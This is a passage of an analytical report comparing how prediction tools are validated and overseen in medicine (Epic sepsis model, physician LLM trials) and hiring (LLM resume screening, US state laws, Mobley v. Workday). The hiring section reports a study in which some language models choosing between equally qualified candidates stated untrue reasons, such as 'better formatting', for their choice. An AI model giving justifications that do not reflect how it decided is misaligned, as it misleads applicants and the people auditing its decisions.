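The test also favored the software. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so they hid every wrong one, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real tool would have to estimate which of its predictions are wrong, so it would still show some wrong ones.

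A judge could likewise take "either" as a sign of danger or of safety. Before adopting its rule, a court should give some judges a file marked "either" and others the same file with no mention of a tool. If the first group detains more or fewer people than the second, the answer is not neutral and the report needs different wording.

### What TRIPOD+AI asks authors to report

Medicine has a shared standard for describing how well a prediction model works. The current version, Collins, Moons and colleagues' *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), covers models built with regression or machine learning. For calibration, its glossary recommends a plot of estimated against observed values, with a smoothed curve drawn from the individual data. *Interpretable machine learning analysis of the impact of tranexamic acid* reproduces the glossary.

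The curve can show errors that are hidden in a table like the invented county's, which sorted defendants into four groups. If a tool overestimates risk at 22% and underestimates it at 28%, the two errors can cancel out within one group, but a curve drawn from enough people would show both.

The TRIPOD standard also calls for authors to publish the complete equation so that others can reproduce and test the model, according to *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, a 2025 review of models for heart patients. COMPAS could not meet this standard because its weights are secret.

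A reporting standard sets no minimum for a model's quality, so authors can follow it fully and still describe a poor model. Many authors also fall well short of the standard. The review of heart models found missing information in every study it included. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis patients, found that fewer than half of the studies had tested their model on outside data.

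### The Epic sepsis model at new hospitals

In 2018, the electronic health records company Epic Systems released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. Like many court tools, it was a proprietary regression model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that when outsiders tested the model, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

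Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that several validations also found poor calibration. One possible cause is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so its predictions may partly have reflected that suspicion.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. For comparison, they set the cutoff score at each site to flag 60% of sepsis cases.

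| Health system | Share of patients with sepsis | AUC | Score needed to flag 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the old one at every site. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and only 7% to 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Epic changed the method at the same time as it addressed the faults in the first version and allowed local adjustment, so the improvement does not prove that complex models are better than simple ones.

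A hospital still cannot safely adopt another hospital's cut-off. Michigan missed 40% of cases with a cut-off of 14, and would have missed more with Emory's cut-off of 37. A county takes the same chance when it borrows another county's definition of "high risk".

The table also shows how a low base rate limits even a good tool. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but four in five of its flags were wrong. Its likelihood ratio was about 14, well above Pollanen's estimate of 2 to 6 for pretrial tools. Hospitals can tolerate false alarms more easily than courts can, because one may lead only to a nurse's visit to the bedside. Even so, staff would have to check or silence 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours.

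Wong and colleagues had to leave some patients out of the AUC because the model is unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, this excluded the 30% of patients with sepsis who met the criteria before then, although a hospital would want to catch them too.

Their definition of sepsis also depended on what doctors did. It required an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so it missed anyone whose sepsis went untreated. An alert could prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small.

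According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. The researchers did not design the study to measure deaths, so it does not show that better predictions save lives.

### Trials with AI-trained physicians

The evidence on training in medicine comes closer to Requirement 6 than most of the experiments with laypeople do. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran two trials with physicians in Pakistan, the first from December 2024 to May 2025 and the second in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had taken a course on using language models. LUMS, the university in Lahore where Qazi teaches, describes the course as 20 hours of structured training that included recognising when the AI is wrong.

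In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians completed up to six written cases in 75 minutes. Those who could consult GPT-4o averaged 71.4% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. After adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points. Both groups took about the same time per case.

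The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. LUMS reports that physicians beat it in 31% of cases, often because it missed a warning sign or something about the patient's circumstances.

Both groups had taken the course, so this trial measures the benefit of access to the model, not of the training. An earlier American trial, Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), found almost no benefit from access to GPT-4. Physicians scored about 76% with it and 74% without it. The course may not explain the difference between the trials, because they used different models and the American physicians already scored 74% without help, so they had less room to improve.

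The second trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the harm from wrong advice. Forty-four physicians could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations on six cases. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
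|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw unaltered advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. The physicians' course had covered critical evaluation of AI output, and they did not have to consult the advice, so training clearly did not fully protect them from the errors. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the harm.

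Wrong suggestions also mislead experienced readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been correct, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest. Court training files should therefore include an error early.

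Helping physicians at the moment of decision has shown more promise. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi and colleagues gave 72 trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a rating of each recommendation, which came from three other language models and was shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

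This is some of the best evidence that a confidence estimate for the individual case can help a trained user. It does not show which part of the display helped, and the traffic light, like any risk category, has cut-offs that users cannot see. Courts also could not copy the method directly. A patient already has the illness, so other models can check the diagnosis against the facts of the case. Nobody can check in advance whether police will arrest a defendant, and three models trained on the same arrest data could all give the same bad estimate.

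All of these trials used written cases. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics published in January 2026, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, and the researchers found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is some evidence against copying, but doctors who ignored the chatbot would have produced the same result. The researchers also did not plant errors to see whether doctors would catch them.

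### What courts could borrow

Much of each requirement applies equally well in a hospital and a court.

| Requirement | Applies in both | Different in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 4: interpretable predictions | Users need to see the inputs, and developers need to test explanations on wrong predictions as well as right ones | A doctor can compare a diagnosis with the patient. The patient shares the doctor's aim, so there is less need for an opponent who can recompute the score. |
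| 5: confidence estimates | Every site needs its own calibration check and its own cut-off, and users need to know how often a flag is right | Treatment often changes the outcome, so the hospital must record who was treated and when |
| 6: user training | Tests need planted errors, with separate marks for sound and faulty advice | Doctors often learn the outcome and can improve from their own cases |

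Reporting standards are the easiest thing for courts to borrow from medicine. A state could count a study as a validation only if it included a calibration curve, the full equation and the result for each local cut-off. This rule would exclude many court studies at first, since few of them report calibration at all.

Before adopting a new tool, a county could also score every defendant for a year without showing anyone the results. The four health systems did something similar after switching to Epic's new model. They kept calculating the old model's scores in the background, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two on the same patients. County staff could check the software against hand-worked cases and compare its predictions with later arrests. Such a trial could have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas before they affected any advice to a judge. The comparison with arrests would still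 cover only the defendants whom judges released, but the new scores could not have influenced which defendants those were.

Courts would find monitoring after adoption harder to copy because they collect outcomes slowly. Michigan recorded 1,345 sepsis cases in four months. The invented county, with 165 arrests a year, would need about eight years to record as many. A state should therefore pool results from several counties while keeping separate counts for each, and should check the software far more often than it checks the outcomes.

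Judges could also use the questions that *From Algorithm to Bedside* suggests doctors ask before trusting a tool. The first question is which decision the tool changes. If nobody can say what should be done differently in response to its output, the tool is not ready for use. In a bail court, a good enough answer would be "people with this score get a reminder and a lift to court", because the county could then check whether they came. It would not be enough to say that the judge will be better informed.

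## Applying the requirements in hiring

Employers use hiring tools to choose whom to interview or reject, so the decision a tool changes is usually clear. Learning whether the tool's advice was right is much harder, because employers never see how the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

Courts face the same selective labels problem, but judges in Dane County gave signature bonds in about three quarters of cases, while an employer may hire one applicant in ten. An arrest is also a recorded event, whereas there is no agreed definition of a good employee. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that accuracy studies often compare a model with human ratings or past hires. A model that does well on that test has learned to imitate recruiters, including their mistakes.

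### What 20 hires show about 200 applicants

Suppose 200 people apply to a company for bookkeeping jobs. A tool estimates each applicant's chance of getting a "good" rating from a supervisor after a year. The company hires 20 people, most of them from the group with the highest estimates.

| Predicted chance | Applicants | Hired | Hires rated good | Rate among hires (95% interval) | Possible rate if the company had hired the whole group |
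|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 16 | 10 | 63% (39% to 82%) | 25% to 85% |
| 40% | 60 | 4 | 2 | 50% (15% to 85%) | 3% to 97% |
| 20% | 100 | 0 | none hired | unknown | 0% to 100% |

The tool predicted 11.2 good ratings among the 20 hires, and supervisors gave 12. The observed-to-expected ratio of 1.07 looks excellent, but it excludes the 180 people who didn't get a job. The last column shows how little the company knows about them. Hiring 2,000 people in the same way would narrow the intervals for the hires, but the bottom row would still be blank.

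Ranking is just as hard to check. If the tool's estimates were right for all 200 applicants, its AUC would be 0.68, about the same as a typical court tool's. Among the 20 hires, it would be only 0.54, because 16 of them have the same estimate. A company that looked only at its own staff might therefore drop a useful tool, or keep a useless one, since the two would be hard to tell apart with 20 people.

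Many hiring tools only rank applicants. The company can check whether hires ranked near the top did better than those ranked lower, but the tool predicts no rate to compare with the outcomes, so calibration does not apply.

The result also depends on the measure. Suppose that 15 of the 20 hires stay for at least two years, but only 8 of those 15 had a good rating after their first year. The tool's figure of 11.2 is close to the number of good ratings but far from both 15 and 8. Statistics can't determine which of these counts the company should care about.

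One large experiment avoided part of this problem by counting outcomes for everyone who applied. Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) reproduces its summary. The researchers randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group. AI interviews raised job offers by 12%, job starts by 18% and the number still employed after 30 days by 17%. Starts and retention rose by about the same amount, so the retention gain seems to come from more people starting work, not from those who started being more likely to stay. Thirty days is too short to show who does the job well, and the AI interviewed applicants without ranking them.

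### Three readers of one ranking

A recruiter, a rejected applicant and an auditor need different things from an interpretable tool. The recruiter needs to see which job requirements an applicant meets and where the evidence is in the CV, so that she can check it in a minute or two. The applicant needs to know what information the employer used and which requirement he fell short on, which a table of rejection rates doesn't show. He also needs a way to correct mistakes. The auditor needs the records of everyone who applied, including those rejected, and access to the same version of the software the employer used. Without records of all the applicants, the auditor can't find out whether the tool rejects older applicants more often, even if each rejection is clearly explained.

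A structured scoring sheet can serve all three requirements. Suppose the bookkeeping company gives 0 to 3 points each for ledger experience, payroll software, qualifications and a short written exercise, and interviews anyone with 8 points or more. An applicant gets 2, 0, 3 and 2, a total of 7. If the scorer overlooked a payroll certificate worth 2 points, the applicant can prove that he would have got an interview without the mistake, much as the defendant in the PSA example could prove the effect of a false pending charge. Anyone can see what the company counted, although the sheet does not show that payroll experience matters for the job, and two scorers may read the same CV differently.

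Now suppose a recruiter gives the 200 CVs to a large language model and asks for a ranking with reasons. The reasons read well and may mention the same payroll certificate, but they are a post-hoc explanation, so the certificate may not have affected the ranking.

Castleman and colleagues tested nine language models on this kind of task. They had two models write CVs that met the stated requirements of 186 real job advertisements. They then added or removed one, two or three qualifications to make pairs in which one candidate was clearly better. They also made pairs with equal qualifications but different signs of race and sex, where a sound screener should decline to choose.

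When the candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% or 90% of pairs, depending on which model had written the CVs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 50% or 59%. With three differences, GPT-5 was right at least 98% of the time. Most models' errors came from declining to choose, which is less harmful than choosing the weaker candidate if a person then reads both CVs. The models' accuracy was on average 9 points lower on real CVs from an online forum than on the model-written ones. Newer models may do better, but an employer would have to test the one it uses.

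Most models chose one candidate in more than 10% of the pairs where both were equally qualified. Some justifications included a statement that the candidates were equally qualified, followed by an untrue reason for the choice, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The researchers do not say how often this happened, but even a few cases show that a stated reason is not evidence of how the model ranked someone.

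An employer can test a model's stated reason for a ranking by removing the factor it cites. If the stated reason for ranking an applicant third is her payroll certificate, staff can delete the certificate from her CV and run the ranking again several times. If she stays third, the certificate probably was not decisive. Staff should also change something that ought not to matter, such as her name. An auditor can learn far more from these tests than from the model's written explanation, but they take many runs, and few applicants could do them themselves.

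The direction of bias is no more predictable than the reasons. *BiasLab* (2026) cites earlier work by Wilson and Caliskan in which models favoured White-associated names in 85% of cases. When Castleman and colleagues forced models to choose between equal candidates, the models tended to select White men least often, though GPT-5 showed almost no difference. The two studies used different models and methods, so an employer can't assume a finding about one tool applies to another. It shouldn't rely on the model for reassurance either, since *BiasLab* found that every model it tested preferred AI-assisted hiring.

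### What the rules ask of employers

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias and the results are public. The audit compares selection rates across groups. Suppose 120 of the bookkeeping applicants are men and 80 are women, and the tool shortlists 26 men and 14 women. The rates are 21.7% and 17.5%, so the women's rate is 0.81 times the men's. The law covers race and ethnicity as well as sex, but not age or disability, and sets no minimum ratio.

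If the company drew 40 names at random, it would do very well in such an audit, because men and women would on average have the same chance of being picked. But the draw would take no account of bookkeeping skill. The audit can therefore expose a tool that excludes one group, but not one that picks the wrong people from every group. Castleman and colleagues suggest that auditors could use their paired CVs to measure both problems. Enforcement is another weakness. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day and reports that the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

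California's civil rights regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, apply existing discrimination law to hiring tools and require employers to keep the related data for four years. The regulations do not require employers to test for bias, but such testing, or the lack of it, can count in a lawsuit.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act before it took effect and replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Law Shifts Employer Accountability from System to Individual Decision* explains that employers must now explain individual decisions, but no longer have to assess a tool's impact in advance or keep testing it. Employers must give rejected applicants a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's part in it within 30 days. Applicants can see the data, correct errors and ask for a human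 review, which the employer must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

This is close to what the Partnership on AI wanted for defendants under Requirement 4, and it gives an applicant more than the New York audit does. But the law doesn't require anyone to check whether the tool identifies good bookkeepers. If an employer lets a language model write the plain-language description, the applicant may also get a well-written explanation that had nothing to do with the ranking. A reviewer who reads only that description would not catch the error.

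National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes another gap in the law. The law excludes a general-purpose language model if nobody has configured or marketed it for consequential decisions and its terms of use prohibit using it for them. A recruiter who pastes CVs into an ordinary chatbot against its terms might therefore be using a tool the law doesn't cover, and probably one that nobody has tested for hiring.

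Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Overhauls Its AI Law*, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. The details were still unsettled in late October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear, on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after the AI company xAI sued over the earlier law.

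### Mobley v. Workday

In the most important American lawsuit over these tools, the court has not yet decided whether any of them discriminates. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. He and other applicants allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. They rely on disparate impact, which means they need to show unequal results but don't need to prove an intention to discriminate, as the law firm Duane Morris explains on its podcast, *The Class Action Weekly Wire*.

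The judge refused to dismiss the case against Workday in 2024. In May 2025 she provisionally let people join a group claim for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 did, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). In June 2026 she allowed claims under California law to go ahead. The plaintiffs asked in September for a class action that could cover millions of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked her to break up the age discrimination group. A hearing is due in March 2027.

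Much of the argument concerns which applicants the tools scored. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the three features in dispute: one compares a CV with a job advertisement, another rates how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for new openings. Workday says that each customer turns on and configures these features itself, that employers make the decisions, and that nothing shows the tools evaluated most of the applications. The plaintiffs reply that Workday's customers all use the same screening system, so a court can judge its effects once for everyone.

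Recording each score and notifying the applicant would settle part of this dispute. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts think such lawsuits may be rare because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. The notices and three-year records required by Colorado's law could change that, even though the law gives applicants no right to sue.

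### Do recruiters catch bad advice?

Most of these rules leave the final decision to a person. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested how well that works by having 181 professional recruiters review 44 CVs each. He gave some recruiters, chosen at random, algorithmic recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. Innovation Growth Lab adds in its summary that recruiters with the lower-quality AI put in more effort and spent more time on each CV. Dell'Acqua attributes the result to people having little reason to stay attentive when a tool is usually right.

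He could measure accuracy because the task had a right answer. As *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) points out, the recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, which an international test of adult skills had already measured. Using those results avoids the missing-outcome problem, but maths ability is only one part of most jobs. The finding means that employers should measure the recruiter and the tool together, since improving the tool may make the pair perform worse. It doesn't mean that they should buy worse tools.

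*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, examined how biased AI advice affects hiring choices. The 528 participants came from an online panel, and most had little or no hiring experience. In each scenario, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone paying attention had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs.

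| Simulated AI advice | Share of scenarios in which the AI favoured White candidates | Estimated chance that a participant picked mostly White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | no advice | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against White candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against White candidates | 0% | 9% |

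Participants followed moderate bias in the advice almost exactly. Their hiring experience made no detectable difference. Severe bias against White candidates made even participants who thought the advice was poor 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates.

Following the AI's advice is easier to excuse than it looks, because the four candidates in each scenario were equally good. Using the AI's suggestion as a tie-breaker doesn't leave the employer with a worse hire, and the experiment doesn't show that people would accept a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw each kind of bias in only one scenario. Two recommended White candidates out of four is unremarkable in a single shortlist and becomes evidence of bias only as part of a pattern over many. Recruiters can't see that pattern by reviewing one shortlist carefully, so somebody has to count across shortlists and show them the totals.

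There is less evidence from Europe. Wilson and colleagues name a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach as the closest to their own. It had 260 participants and 520 scenarios, with advice that favoured German or Turkish candidates. They list it among several studies with conflicting findings on whether people correct an AI's bias or make it worse. The EU AI Act, which also treats hiring tools as high-risk, relies on human oversight even though that question is unsettled. In a commentary for Brookings, the University of Washington team argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short for this reason.

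The closest thing to training that Wilson and colleagues tested was an implicit association test, a sorting exercise that many companies use to make staff aware of unconscious bias. They didn't test a warning. In half of the design, participants took the test before choosing candidates. Those who did were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about status. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. The researchers also don't report that the test reduced the influence of the AI's advice, which is the effect an employer would need. The University of Washington (2025) suggests that such tests and teaching people about AI may help, but this evidence doesn't establish that they do.

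### Checking a hiring tool against the job

Requirement 4 transfers best to hiring, because an applicant can correct a false entry even if no one knows how well he would have done the job. That is a good reason to prefer the scoring sheet for a high-stakes ranking. A language model could still help by finding the relevant lines in each CV, provided that a person checks them and the ranking is based on the published points.

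Requirement 5 needs a substitute, because no employer can honestly say that a rejected applicant had a 20% chance of becoming a good employee. An employer can instead test whether its ranking matches how well applicants perform a skill the job demands. Before anyone sees the ranking, the bookkeeping company could pick 50 of the 200 applicants at random and pay them to spend an hour correcting a faulty ledger. Markers who don't know the applicants' names or scores then decide who passes.

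About 25 of the 50 would come from the group that the company never hires from. If 6 of them passed, the pass rate for that group would be 24%, with an interval of about 11% to 43%. This would fill a row that was blank, but the interval is still wide, so the company should pool several rounds of hiring. The recruiter's screen could then show a claim that somebody has checked, "6 of 25 tested applicants with a score like this passed the ledger exercise". That result would not cover punctuality or getting on with clients, so the company would need to keep those judgments separate and say who made them.

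Requirement 6 applies in hiring too, but employers have little evidence to help them choose a training course. The field lacks a trial in which professional recruiters use an AI that sometimes recommends a clearly weaker candidate. Half the recruiters would get training with such cases and a running count of how many candidates the tool had recommended from each group. If untrained recruiters accepted the weaker candidate 60% of the time and training cut that to 45%, a trial with about 170 recruiters in each half, each judging one such file, would have a good chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should test the recruiters again some months later, using a tool that has been right for weeks, because Dell'Acqua's results suggest that recruiters will have stopped checking its recommendations by then.
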